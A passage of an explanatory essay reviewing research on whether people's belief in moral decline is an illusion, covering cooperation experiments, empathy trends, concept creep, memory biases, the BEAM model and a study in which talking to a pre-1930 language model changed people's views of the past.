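The researchers think the rise may be specific to dealings with strangers. In VU Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years*, co-author Paul van Lange suggests that people in an urban society increasingly depend on strangers and gradually learn to treat them like acquaintances. If so, we can learn little from the experiments about how people treat their families or neighbours, and cooperation with strangers could rise while neighbourliness declines.

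Cooperation in these games has also risen in China. In *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024) pooled 254 Chinese studies from 1999 to 2019, with 29,249 participants. The increase was larger than in the United States, despite the shorter period.

The American experiments make it less likely that trust fell because strangers had become more selfish. They also show that people can be wrong about a trend without thinking poorly of others. Mastroianni writes on Experimental History that the participants he and Gilbert asked about these games slightly overestimated how often people cooperate, even though they thought cooperation had declined.

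### Empathy among students

One well-known measure of empathy did get worse for a generation. *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (Konrath and colleagues, 2011) combined 72 samples, totaling 13,737 students, who had completed an empathy questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Scores fell for empathic concern, meaning sympathy for people in trouble, and somewhat less for perspective taking, meaning the effort to see things as others do.

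Language Log's *Psycho kids today* puts the fall in empathic concern at about 10 percent, from 3.9 to 3.5 on the questionnaire's scale between the mid-1980s and 2007. The correlation between the year and a sample's average score was −0.38, so the year explained about 14 percent of the variance. This figure is not comparable with the 0.3 percent in study 4, because Konrath and colleagues compared the averages of whole samples, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals.

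*The Kids Are Alright* (Konrath, Davis and colleagues, 2022) later extended the series to 2018 and added two large surveys of young Americans. It found that empathy had declined until 2008 and then began to increase after the Great Recession. *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018* (Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2024) also reports a curved trend. The recovery may be incomplete. *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?* (Vitaglione and Van Allen, 2024) found that students' emotional empathy had recovered but that their cognitive empathy, the ability to understand other people's feelings, was still falling. However, its sample of 178 students is too small to settle the matter.

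Someone who said in 2008 that students were less empathetic than their parents' generation had been would have been right by this measure, but mostly wrong to predict that the decline would continue.

The questionnaire measures how students describe themselves, which can change without their behavior changing. Between 1979 and 2008, students' ratings of their own empathy fell, but students in the cooperation experiments were no less generous to strangers than before. Students may have felt less sympathy but followed the same norms, or they may have become less inclined to flatter themselves.

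The empathy series also shows a weakness in study 4 that Alexander does not mention. Mastroianni and Gilbert fitted a straight line to the results for each question, and a straight line through a fall followed by an equal recovery is flat, so some of their stable series could contain a decline that later reversed. This would not support the popular belief, since people say morality is still getting worse.

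### A verdict by type of behaviour

The Harvard Gazette's *moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023) describes Mastroianni and Gilbert's paper as evidence that kindness, honesty and civility have held steady or perhaps increased in recent decades. That summary is fair for kindness and civility since about 2000, but it overstates the evidence on honesty.

| What might have changed | Evidence | Verdict |
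|---|---|---|
| Respectful treatment and small favours to strangers | Repeated surveys, mostly since about 2000 | Flat, though a slow change could have escaped notice |
| Cooperation with strangers | Experiments in the United States, 1956–2017, and China, 1999–2019 | Slightly better |
| Treatment of African Americans, gay people and disabled people | Mainly people's own comparisons with the past | Probably better, but poorly measured |
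| Students' empathy | Questionnaires, 1979–2018 | Worse until about 2008, then better |
| Trust in other people | Surveys since the 1970s | Worse, but this is a belief about conduct |
| Honesty when nobody is checking | No long series of direct tests | Unmeasured |
| Kindness among neighbours before the 1970s | Almost none | Unmeasured |

Honesty is difficult to study with surveys because a dishonest person can also lie to the pollster. Researchers could measure it directly by leaving wallets in public places and counting how many are returned. A single round can show whether people are more honest than others expect, but to find a trend, researchers would have to repeat the experiment in the same places decades later.

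Records of war, slavery and murder go back much further, and Mastroianni and Gilbert cite historical research showing that such cruelty has become far less common over the centuries. These records would be a poor way to fill the gaps in the table. Mastroianni says on Experimental History that judging everyday morality by homicide rates is like estimating the number of firecrackers by counting nuclear warheads.

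Strangers have therefore probably not become much less kind since 2000. Neighbours could have been kinder or more honest in 1955, but the surveys do not go back far enough to show whether they were.

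## Moral standards that change while people judge by them

Even with a complete record of how neighbours behaved in 1955, comparing them with neighbours today would require deciding what counts as good behaviour and applying the same standard to both years. People who tell pollsters that morality is declining may not do this. Some may keep the standards of their youth after most others have dropped them. People may also become stricter as a problem shrinks, or more lenient as it grows.

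### The standards of one's youth

In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, Alexander says that none of the hundred or so polls Mastroianni and Gilbert used to measure present morality concerned sex, marriage, drugs, patriotism, hard work or religion. For an American born in 1940, those subjects may have made up most of morality. Besides the fall in church membership, Alexander cites a rise in premarital sex from 20 to 75 percent between 1940 and 2020, and a rise in marijuana use from 4 to 49 percent. The share of men of prime working age outside the labour force rose from 3 to 12 percent.

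Alexander suggests that each generation sees a real decline by the moral standards it learned in childhood. Americans in 2020 do badly by the standards of 1940 largely because they are not trying to meet them. In a footnote, he distinguishes this drift in standards from a failure to live up to standards that people still hold. If Americans had condemned adultery in 1940 but committed it anyway, and had given it up by 1980, they would have improved by the standards of 1940. People will see a decline whenever the drift outweighs improvements of that kind.

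In study 5b, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 387 Americans how kind, honest, nice and good people were at each of five dates. Alexander thinks changing moral standards explain the results better than rosy memories do.

| Date | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| Year the participant turned 20 | 4.96 |
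| 2021 | 4.27 |

If people measure every period against the morals of their childhood, they should give lower ratings to periods long before and after it. The ratings dip slightly for 40 years before birth, but the dip is not statistically significant. Mastroianni and Gilbert's explanation fits these ratings at least as well, since it predicts no decline before birth because people have no memories of that time. The study did not ask about participants' school years, when they presumably learned their morals, so it cannot show whether ratings peak then.

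Mastroianni and Gilbert read Livy's complaint about moral decline as a description of how ordinary Romans behaved in daily life. They reason that if kindness and honesty had fallen steadily ever since, people today would not treat each other far better than their ancestors did. Alexander replies that Livy had a different morality in mind, which included honouring the household gods, staying chaste until marriage and then having many children, fighting bravely, and showing respect to the nobility. One old Roman law allowed a husband to kill his wife if he caught her drinking, and Alexander thinks Livy was partly complaining that Romans were no longer willing to do this. By such standards, two thousand years of moral decline is not an absurd idea. Livy and most modern Americans would consider each other "morally insane".

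Alexander infers this list from Roman custom, however, and Livy names no particular vice in the passage that Mastroianni and Gilbert quote. Livy was also describing a collapse that had begun long before his birth, so he can't have relied only on the standards and memories of his childhood. He also needed stories about early Rome, which may have been flattering. He was probably right that Romans had given up some of their ancestors' customs, but we can't tell from his complaint whether they had also become less kind or honest.

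When someone judges by a moral standard that many others have abandoned, whether the decline she sees is an illusion depends on what she claims. If she says that fewer Americans belong to churches than before, she is right. If she adds that Americans are therefore morally worse, she is making a value judgment, and people who think churchgoing has nothing to do with morality disagree with her about values, not facts. She is under an illusion only if she also wrongly concludes that people treat each other worse than they used to. Answers to Gallup's question about "moral values" cannot show which of these claims a respondent is making.

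People who agree on which traits are virtues may still weigh them differently. Alexander suggests that growing wealth makes hard work and chastity less necessary and compassion easier, so we might expect the first two to decline and compassion to grow. Whether morality as a whole has risen or fallen would then depend on how much weight each virtue gets.

### Standards that widen as a problem shrinks

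People can also change their standard without meaning to. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the rest, that share fell to 6 percent after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue.

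The researchers tried to prevent this in further experiments. They warned students that blue dots would become less common, told them to be consistent, and offered ten dollars each to the five most consistent participants, but the shift still occurred. It also occurred with more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare in a series of 800 computer-generated ones, students began to see more neutral faces as threatening. In another experiment, students acted as an ethics board reviewing 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

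Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work to reduce a social problem may not recognise their success, because they judge each new case against the milder cases that now surround it. The invented figures below show how this could happen in a school.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents | 40 | 10 |
| Mild incidents | 60 | 30 |
| What people call bullying | Severe incidents only | Severe and mild incidents |
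| Reported cases of bullying | 40 | 40 |

Severe bullying has fallen by three quarters and mild bullying by half, yet bullying seems as common as ever. It would seem more common only if people widened their standard for what counts as bullying faster than the problem shrank. This widening therefore explains why people overlook progress better than it explains why most of them report a decline.

Later experiments with simple shapes and colours mostly support the effect but show that it depends on the circumstances. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Participants widened their idea of blue, as before, when they were not told whether their answers were right, but narrowed it when they got feedback after every dot. The researchers think people without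 feedback notice themselves saying "blue" less often and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice that they are wrongly calling too many dots blue. Everyday moral judgment is closer to the version without feedback, since nobody can tell us authoritatively whether a remark was rude.

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two more successful replications with colours. But a psychologist reported in March 2026 that his student had failed to replicate the original dot experiment online. He was commenting on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page where researchers look for replication partners, and gave no details, so his report is weak evidence.

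The evidence on social judgments is more mixed. One team found that as young women saw more pictures of thin bodies, they became more likely to call an in-between body overweight. Clearer Thinking repeated that experiment in 2024 with 201 women and found no significant effect. It doesn't consider this strong evidence against the original finding, because participants saw very few bodies of the sizes at which the effect was most likely. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2025 paper in which Albrecht and Spektor report their own computer simulations, notes that earlier experiments found the effect when people judged women's bodies but not men's, which is odd if the effect comes from a general feature of the mind.

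One possible explanation is that people judge a case partly by its rank among recent cases and partly by where it falls between the most extreme ones. A 2022 study by Levari supports this, finding that the effect shrank or disappeared when the remaining cases of the rare category became more extreme. By analogy, people who still hear about horrific murders might not start treating pushing and shoving as serious violence, even as violence falls.

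Each of these experiments lasted a single session, so they don't show that moral standards shift over decades. The best evidence of such a shift comes from the language of psychology. Haslam (2016) called the gradual widening of ideas about harm "concept creep" and described six cases: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* recounts that psychologists in the 1970s used "bullying" for children's aggression that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone weaker. The word later spread to new settings, such as workplaces and the internet, which Haslam calls horizontal creep. It also came to cover milder behaviour, such as a single unintended slight, which he calls vertical creep.

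The meaning of "racism" has also widened. According to *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, people after the Second World War used the word mainly for the belief that some races are naturally superior. Later writers extended it to any process that keeps a subordinate group excluded, intentionally or not. Two people who disagree about whether racism has declined may therefore be using different definitions.

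The effect seen in the dot experiment explains only part of concept creep. Haslam (2020) lists changes in how common harm is as one cause, along with growing cultural sensitivity to harm and deliberate attempts to change a word's meaning for political ends. The last two would widen a concept even if harm had not become less common.

A wider concept is not necessarily a mistake. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but that a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. Haslam told the New Statesman (2022) that a sensitive definition of harm reveals distress and misbehaviour "that we had previously tolerated – and that's a good thing". He may well be right about how we should judge the present, but finding the trend still requires applying the new definition to the past. For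 example, a teacher who now recognises exclusion as bullying would also have to count the exclusion that happened among children in 1975, when nobody recorded it.

Widening a concept may also make the harm seem milder. In *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023) showed participants either borderline or severe examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. Participants found the broader concepts less serious. People could therefore believe that bullying is as common as ever but worry about it less.

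### Standards that drop as conditions worsen

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a sociologist and United States senator, described the opposite change in his essay "Defining Deviancy Down" (1993). He argued that deviant behaviour in America had grown beyond what the community could acknowledge, and that Americans had responded by treating much of it as normal. The murder of seven gangsters in Chicago on St Valentine's Day 1929 shocked the country. By the 1990s, Moynihan thought, Americans had grown used to killing on that scale.

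If the school's figures are reversed, they also show how a decline in conduct can look like stability. Severe incidents rise from 10 to 40 and mild ones from 30 to 60, but people stop counting the mild ones, so the number of reported cases stays at 40.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that standards can drop in this way. When Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 percent, students became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. Familiarity can also make people more tolerant of a particular wrong. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* confirmed an earlier finding that people condemn a false headline less after seeing it repeatedly. An abstract by Effron and Brady, reprinted in Lewis's *Normalizing* (2025), proposes that repeated news of a transgression dulls people's emotional response to it, but that a competing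 process also operates when the news comes from many sources. None of these experiments tests Moynihan's claim about a whole society, but they make it psychologically plausible.

His thesis suggests a different reading of Mastroianni and Gilbert's results. Suppose people have become less helpful, and respondents have lowered their standard for what counts as helpful. Ratings of the present would stay flat over time, but respondents who remembered how people used to behave would still correctly report a decline when pollsters asked them to compare past and present. Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute this same combination of answers to an illusion.

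This reading works only if respondents rate the present by a lowered standard but still remember the past accurately when they compare the two. That is possible, since someone can call today's traffic normal and also know that it has doubled. It is less plausible for young adults, who have little experience of any earlier standard but are just as likely to report a decline. They may instead never learn how much has been lost, as also happens when baselines reset between generations.

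### Do questions about kindness avoid the problem?

Most liberals presumably don't object to premarital sex or marijuana, yet liberals in Mastroianni and Gilbert's studies also thought that people had become less "kind, honest, nice, and good". This is strong evidence that Alexander's explanation is incomplete.

It doesn't rule out the explanation, because one of the four words is "good". Someone who thinks good people go to church could reasonably rate 2020 lower than 1960. Each participant gave a single rating for all four words, so the effect of "good" can't be separated from that of "kind".

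Ideas of kindness can change as well. When Mastroianni and Gilbert collected polls about moral decline, they left out topics whose moral relevance had changed considerably, such as men holding doors for women. That makes sense if they wanted a standard everybody shares. But an 80-year-old may regard holding the door as ordinary consideration, and if men do it less, he has noticed a real change that the researchers chose not to measure.

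Respondents may also have changed what they mean by "respect" or "kind" while pollsters kept asking the same questions. If concept creep has widened what counts as disrespectful or unkind, people now take offence at things that earlier respondents would have overlooked, and behaviour has improved even though ratings stayed flat. That would strengthen the case that the decline is illusory. But if people now expect less of strangers, flat ratings could mean that behaviour has got worse. The evidence for concept creep seems stronger, but it mostly concerns harm, and standards for ordinary manners could have changed differently. Alexander says he would remain agnostic about whether "honest" and "kind" had changed their meaning.

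Changing moral standards have little effect on answers to questions about specific acts, and none on measures of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the rules of the game determine what counts as cooperation. A changing standard therefore can't explain why people wrongly believed that cooperation in the game had fallen.

Changing standards could still explain much of what people mean when they tell Gallup that moral values are getting worse. Pollsters could measure the change by asking in every survey how wrong the same act is, such as a passenger refusing to give up a seat to an elderly woman. If the answers grew harsher or milder over the years, researchers would know which way the standard had moved and could correct the other ratings for it.

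## Rosy retrospection and other biases of memory

Remembering the past too favorably might explain mistakes about moral trends that changing standards cannot. Psychologists have found that people often remember events as better than they were, or at least feel better about them than they did at the time. But nearly all of this research concerns people's own lives, and remembering one's own past fondly does not lead directly to believing that strangers used to be kinder.

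### Holidays that improve in memory

Rosy retrospection is people's tendency to remember an event as better than they rated it while it was happening. *A theory of temporal adjustments of the evaluation of events* (Mitchell and Thompson, 1994) paired it with "rosy prospection", the tendency to expect an event to be better than it turns out to be.

*Temporal Adjustments in the Evaluation of Events* (Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues, 1997) compared what people expected before an event, experienced during it and remembered afterwards. The events were a trip to Europe, a Thanksgiving vacation and a three-week bicycle trip in California. In all three cases, people expected, and later remembered, a better time than they had.

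During the events, people had more negative thoughts, apparently because of distractions, disappointment and a less positive view of themselves. Within days these thoughts had lost their influence, and people rated the events much more highly.

Cyclists who enjoyed the bicycle trip less than they had expected later recalled that it had roughly met their expectations. They may have filled the gaps in their memories with what they already believed. If people do the same when they remember society, a belief in moral decline might lead them to remember the past as kinder, rather than result from such memories.

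Nostalgia is a sentimental longing for the past, and it need not involve a mistake. A woman can miss her first year in a freezing student flat and still remember that she was miserable there. She would show rosy retrospection only if she now said she had been happy.

### Feelings that fade

In the fading affect bias, the unpleasant feelings attached to memories fade faster than the pleasant ones. Mastroianni gave the Harvard Gazette the example of a teenager being turned down for a prom date. The rejection feels terrible at the time but may seem funny years later, whereas a wonderful prom remains a pleasant memory.

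*Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!* (Walker, Skowronski and Thompson, 2003) reviews the evidence for this bias, which goes back to an experiment from 1932. The best evidence comes from diaries. In three studies by Walker, Vogl and Thompson, people wrote down events from their daily lives and rated each one from −3 (extremely unpleasant) to 3 (extremely pleasant). After three and a half months, a year or four and a half years, they rated how each event made them feel at that point. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings were equally intense at the start, and both weakened over time, but the unpleasant ones weakened more.

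People first rated each event in their diaries when it happened, which rules out one alternative explanation for the fading. If researchers had asked only afterwards how bad an event had felt, people might have exaggerated, and the feeling would have seemed to fade more than it did.

Walker and colleagues conclude that the feelings really do fade, and they regard this as healthy coping rather than an error of memory. That makes the bias different from rosy retrospection. A man may feel little about his divorce today and still remember accurately that it was awful.

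The difference matters because respondents to surveys about moral decline rate how kind people were, not how they now feel about the past. Faded feelings can produce an illusory decline only if respondents judge the past by their present feelings. This is plausible, since few people have anything better to go on when they rate the kindness of the whole country in 2005, but the diary studies do not show it.

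Besides the fading of feelings, Mastroianni and Gilbert cite research in which people forgot more of the negative events than of the positive ones, or misremembered negative events as positive. The evidence on forgetting is mixed. In a 1970 study that Walker and colleagues describe, unpleasant feelings faded more than pleasant ones over a week, but people recalled unpleasant and pleasant events equally well.

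### When memory does not flatter the past

Mild depression appears to remove the fading affect bias. In one experiment, 65 people each recalled six emotionally intense events and rated how they had felt at the time and how they felt now. Unpleasant feelings had faded more than pleasant ones for the 46 people who were not depressed, but both had faded equally for the 19 with mild depression. A second experiment with 337 students from three different kinds of university found much the same result. Both ratings in the first experiment came from memory, so the depressed participants may have differed in how they remembered their original feelings rather than in how those feelings faded.

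Rosy retrospection has exceptions. In a 2003 study by Derrick Wirtz and colleagues, 41 people reported their emotions before, during and after a vacation. Afterwards, they remembered both their positive and their negative emotions as stronger than they had reported during the vacation.

Age and personality may also matter. Carmen Zurbriggen and colleagues (2021) asked roughly 120 Swiss children how they felt at random moments during a school week, and then asked them to look back on that week. At 12, the children remembered the week as better than it had been, but when they were asked again at 15, they remembered their latest week as worse than it had been. Another study, which followed 179 adults, found that extraverts' memories tended to be too positive and neurotic people's too negative.

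These studies cover days or weeks, but people who complain of moral decline are usually thinking of decades. The surveys that Prati and Senik used cover decades, and people in them on average understated their past happiness. So people have no general tendency to remember the past as better than it was. Whether they do seems to depend on what they are remembering and how long ago it was.

### From one's own past to everyone else's

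Someone who remembers a rainy camping trip as delightful misremembers a few days of her own life. To conclude that people in general were kinder then, she would have to judge millions of strangers, most of whom she knew about only from the news or gossip. There are good reasons to doubt that people misremember strangers' behaviour in the same way they misremember a holiday.

According to Psychology in Action's *Seeing the World Through a Rosy-Colored Lens*, Mitchell and Thompson's 1994 chapter suggests that rosy retrospection is more likely when an event is positive, involves the person directly, is under her control and requires no important decision. It therefore seems less likely for a report that someone has robbed a pensioner in another city, which is negative, involves nobody she knows and is outside her control.

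The diary studies have a similar limitation. Across eight sets of diaries, 229 people recorded 23,202 events from their own lives, of which about 60 percent were pleasant and 26 percent unpleasant. Walker and colleagues think the bad feelings fade because people work hard to get over unpleasant events. A newspaper reader has little to get over when a stranger is robbed. Her distress might fade more slowly because she makes no effort to cope with it, or more quickly because the robbery never mattered much to her.

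People may even remember bad behaviour better than good. Psychology in Action describes a 1979 experiment in which participants remembered sentences about a person's unpleasant behaviour better than sentences about desirable or neutral behaviour. If the same were true over many years, people would remember the past as full of people behaving badly. But the experiment tested memory for sentences, and people could remember a misdeed clearly long after it stopped upsetting them.

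The two kinds of memory might be connected if people use their own past as a sample. A man who remembers friendly neighbours on the street where he grew up could infer that people everywhere were friendlier then. But Mastroianni and Gilbert's participants said that people they had known for years had become kinder since 2005, so anyone who generalised from acquaintances ought to conclude that society was improving.

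The other possibility is that impressions from the news fade much as unpleasant personal memories do. Mastroianni and Gilbert's explanation depends on something like this being true. A diary study could help test it by having people rate news stories about strangers on the day they read them and again ten years later.

### Change in oneself

People can also be wrong about a trend without misremembering the past. In *When Change in the Self Is Mistaken for Change in the World* (2003), Eibach, Libby and Gilovich argued that people who have changed may believe that the world has changed instead. Becoming a parent is one of their examples. A new father notices hazards he used to ignore, such as speeding cars and broken glass in the playground. If he does not realise that he has become more watchful, he may conclude that the neighbourhood has become more dangerous.

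The same could happen to anyone growing up. A child hears little about fraud or assault because adults keep them from her, but by 40 she hears about them every day. She may remember her childhood impressions accurately, but they were of a small, well-protected part of the world.

Mastroianni and Gilbert's data give little support to the parental version of this idea. Parents and non-parents did not differ significantly in studies 2a, 2b, 2c or 5b, and in study 5a non-parents saw significantly more decline. These comparisons were exploratory and concerned kindness, whereas parenthood might mainly affect people's sense of danger. The 2024 replication of study 5b also found a significant difference, but its report is inconsistent about the direction. According to the text, parents saw more decline, but the sign of the coefficient appears to imply that they saw less.

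Growing up is a more promising explanation for the drop that people report between their birth and today, but it does not explain why they also see a decline over short periods of adult life. Participants in study 2b, who were about 37 on average, thought people had become less kind since 2010, when most of the participants were already adults and could follow the news.

### The BEAM mechanism

Mastroianni and Gilbert's own explanation, biased exposure and memory (BEAM), combines two biases. People hear mostly bad things about strangers, partly because the news concentrates on bad behaviour, so the present looks bad. The bad things they heard in earlier years have faded in memory, so the past looks better. Mastroianni told Nautilus that people can therefore look bad every day and always seem to have been better in the past.

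Some simple algebra, simplified from the mathematical model in the supplement to Mastroianni and Gilbert's paper, shows how this works. Suppose people rate the kindness of others on a seven-point scale, and an accurate rating would be *P* for some past year and *N* for now.

- Bad news lowers the rating of the present by an amount *e*, so people rate the present at *N* − *e*.
- Bad news lowered people's rating of the past year by the same amount at the time. A share *f* of that effect has since faded, so they now rate the past year at *P* − (1 − *f*)*e*.
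- The change that people report is the first rating minus the second, which comes to (*N* − *P*) − *fe*.

The reported change is the true change minus *f* times *e*. If kindness has not changed, *e* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.75, people will report a fall of about 0.68 points. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity directly. The table shows how the result changes with *f* and *e*.

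| Situation | True change | *e* | *f* | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bad news, which fades | 0 | 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.68 |
| Mostly bad news, which never fades | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Good and bad news in balance | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Mostly good news, which fades | 0 | −0.4 | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| Real improvement, mostly bad news | +0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.38 |
| Real decline, mostly bad news | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.98 |

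Bad news makes people think poorly of others, but they see a decline only if its effect also fades over time. The fourth row roughly describes friends and family, about whom people hear mostly good things, and it fits the finding that participants thought the people they knew had improved.

This account is attractive mainly because it explains both of Mastroianni and Gilbert's central results. If *N* and *e* stay constant, people will rate the present the same in 1990, 2005 and 2020, and will say each time that things used to be better. The account does not show that *N* has in fact stayed constant. As the last two rows show, people with these biases report a decline whether conduct is improving or worsening, though a larger one when it is worsening.

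The simplified version also shows that the fading affect bias may be less important than it seems. Suppose bad news lowers a rating by 1.5 points and good news raises it by 0.6, which gives the same *e* of 0.9. If both effects fade by half, the past year's rating is only 0.45 points too low, and people report a fall of 0.45 points. This requires no bias in memory, because good and bad impressions fade equally. If bad impressions fade faster, the reported fall is larger. So biased exposure and ordinary forgetting alone could create the illusion, provided that people who forget what they heard return to a neutral opinion.

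The speed at which impressions fade is a bigger difficulty. The travellers' memories improved within days, and the longest of the diary studies by Walker, Vogl and Thompson lasted four and a half years. If fading were complete after about five years, people should see the same drop since 2010 as since 2000. Participants in study 2a reported a drop of 0.37 points since 2010 and 0.52 since 2000. BEAM can explain the difference only if some fading continues for at least a second decade. It may, but the diary studies were too short to test this.

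BEAM's predictions about age also depend on the speed of fading. Mastroianni cites the agreement between young and old people on the yearly rate of decline as support for the theory. BEAM predicts this agreement if fading is very slow. If fading is fast, everyone should report the same total drop since birth, whether they are 25 or 65. Studies 2c and 5b fit the first prediction, while the replication fits the second better, because age made no significant difference to the total. Since BEAM can accommodate both results, neither gives it much support.

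### Years before one's own birth

BEAM also predicts that people should see little or no change within the years before they were born, because they have no fading impressions of that time. The ratings in study 5b fit this prediction. They barely changed up to the year of the participant's birth (5.13), then fell to 4.96 for the year the participant turned 20 and to 4.27 for 2021.

The Transparent Replications team found the same pattern in Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024). Unlike the original researchers, they published their analysis plan beforehand. Before they collected data, Mastroianni told them it would be very surprising if people saw decline at both points before their birth and improvement at both points after it. That did not happen. Ratings for the year of birth were 0.04 points lower than for 20 years before birth, and ratings for 20 years before birth were 0.09 points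 higher than for 40 years before. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were small enough for the team to treat the ratings as equivalent.

These ratings give a rough idea of what *e* and *f* would have to be. Suppose that kindness has not changed and that bad news does not affect the rating for the year of birth. In study 5b, the rating for the present is then 0.86 points too low, which is *e*. The rating for the year the participant turned 20 is still 0.17 points too low, so about 80 percent of the effect has faded, which is *f*. The same calculation for the replication gives an *e* of 1.04 and an *f* of about 70 percent. These values describe the results but do not test the theory, because two adjustable values can always fit two differences.

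The results count against the idea that people simply absorb stories about a golden age from their culture. If they did, they should also see a decline before their birth. But many other explanations predict the same pattern as BEAM. If people mistake growing up for a change in the world, the decline should also begin within their own lifetimes. Alexander's suggestion that people judge by the morals of their childhood can account for much of the pattern. Ignorance may be enough to explain why people see no decline before their birth. Participants in the replication were told to give their best guess about times when they were not alive, and someone who knows nothing about 1930 or 1950 has no reason to rate them differently.

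Mastroianni and Gilbert write that the illusion surely has several causes and that their studies "do not directly implicate the BEAM mechanism" but do make it a candidate for future research. Clearer Thinking repeats this caution. To test the mechanism properly, researchers would have to change what people hear about strangers, or how quickly they forget it, and see whether the perceived decline changed.

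### Changing people's picture of 1930

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to produce text from examples. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, published September 2026) changed what people knew about the past by having 121 people interact with Talkie, a language model trained only on English text published before 1930. Another 119 people did the same tasks with GPT-5.5, a modern model. The participants lived in the United States or Britain, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

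Participants chatted with the model and then tried to predict its answers to moral questions. For example, they guessed whether it would say that a married woman taking a paid job was good, bad or neither if her husband could already support the household, and what reason it would give. They had up to three attempts at each of four such questions, with feedback after every attempt. Before and after the session, they rated how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago, and how well people in each period lived up to those values.

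| Perceived change over 100 years | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people value being good | Pre-1930 | −0.80 | +0.07 |
| How much people value being good | Modern | −0.61 | −0.54 |
| How well people live up to their values | Pre-1930 | −1.05 | −0.23 |
| How well people live up to their values | Modern | −0.86 | −0.65 |

After talking to the pre-1930 model, participants on average no longer thought that people today value goodness less than people did a century ago. They lowered their rating of the past from 5.49 to 4.66, while their rating of the present barely changed. They still thought that people today live up to their values slightly less well than people did then, but the gap was much smaller.

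Participants also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. When the researchers asked directly whether people valued being good more or less than 100 years ago, the share answering "less" fell from 61 to 41 percent. So about two in five participants still saw a decline in values after the session, even though the average perceived decline had disappeared.

The starting ratings fit the results of study 5b. Before the session, participants who later used the pre-1930 model rated people 100 years ago at 5.49 and people 20 years ago at 5.62, so they evidently thought the decline was recent rather than century-long.

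As Yakura and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment provides little evidence about fading memories, because none of the participants could remember 1930. It does show that people hold their opinions of the distant past weakly. In a session that typically lasted 22 minutes, participants lowered their rating of a generation by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. This fits the idea that people know little about such times and fall back on a favourable guess.

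Why they changed their minds is less clear. The two models differed in size, style and ability as well as in the period of their training data. Participants also knew which kind of model they had, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A fairer comparison is possible, since Talkie's developers also released a model with the same design trained on modern web text.

The topics of conversation may have mattered even more. Participants often asked the pre-1930 model about women's rights, race and homosexuality, on which its answers were likely to sound harsh. They may then have rated the whole period lower, including how kind people were to their neighbours. A model trained on old books and newspapers also reflects the people who could get published, and it reflects what they professed much more than how they behaved.

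The researchers took the second set of ratings within minutes of the session, so the effect may not last. Even if it does, participants may not have become more accurate. They correctly learned that many writers before 1930 held views that now seem unjust, but no survey from that time recorded how ordinary people treated one another.

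## Complaints about the younger generation

Polls about moral decline go back only to 1949, so people who want to show that the belief is older usually quote old complaints about the young. Some of these quotations are genuine. The Greek poet Hesiod, writing around 700 BCE, foretold a time when children would dishonour their ageing parents. Horace wrote in his *Odes* that his parents' generation was worse than his grandparents', his own was worse still, and the next would be even worse. The London minister Thomas Barnes complained in 1624 that "youth were never more sawcie". Protzko and Schooler (2019) quote him at the start of *Kids these days*, the main psychological research on such complaints.

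The most popular quotation, in which Socrates complains that children love luxury, have bad manners and show contempt for authority, is misattributed. Quote Investigator (2010) traced the words to a 1907 dissertation on Greek education by Kenneth John Freeman, a Cambridge student. Freeman was summarising ancient complaints in his own words and did not claim to be quoting anyone. Munsey's Magazine combined two of his passages in 1921, and the Oakland Tribune attributed his words to Socrates in 1922. Newspapers around the world have repeated them since. They also appear in Character Lab's *Kids today*, an article arguing that people's intuitions about children are wrong.

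Plato wrote about disrespectful youths in a passage of the *Republic* that Suzanne (1999) identifies, where Socrates describes fathers who fear their sons and teachers who flatter their pupils. But Socrates is explaining how too much freedom turns a democracy into a tyranny, and does not say that young Athenians are worse than their parents were.

Even a list of genuine quotations can't show that people have always complained. Skeptophilia's *Saucy savagery* (2023) lists seven, from Aristotle to a Leeds newspaper of 1938. Four date from between 1904 and 1938, and one of those is Freeman's summary. The list has nothing from the more than 1,600 years between Horace and Barnes. Anyone who looks for complaints in a century that left many books will find a few, even if most writers then admired the young, and nobody counts the texts that praise young people or don't mention them.

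The complaints that survive may also be unrepresentative. The blogger Thingfinder (2019) suggests that civilisations produce most of their literature at their peak or just after it, so many of the surviving complaints would come from times when the young really were worse. He offers no evidence for this, but the surviving complaints could be either more or less accurate than typical ones.

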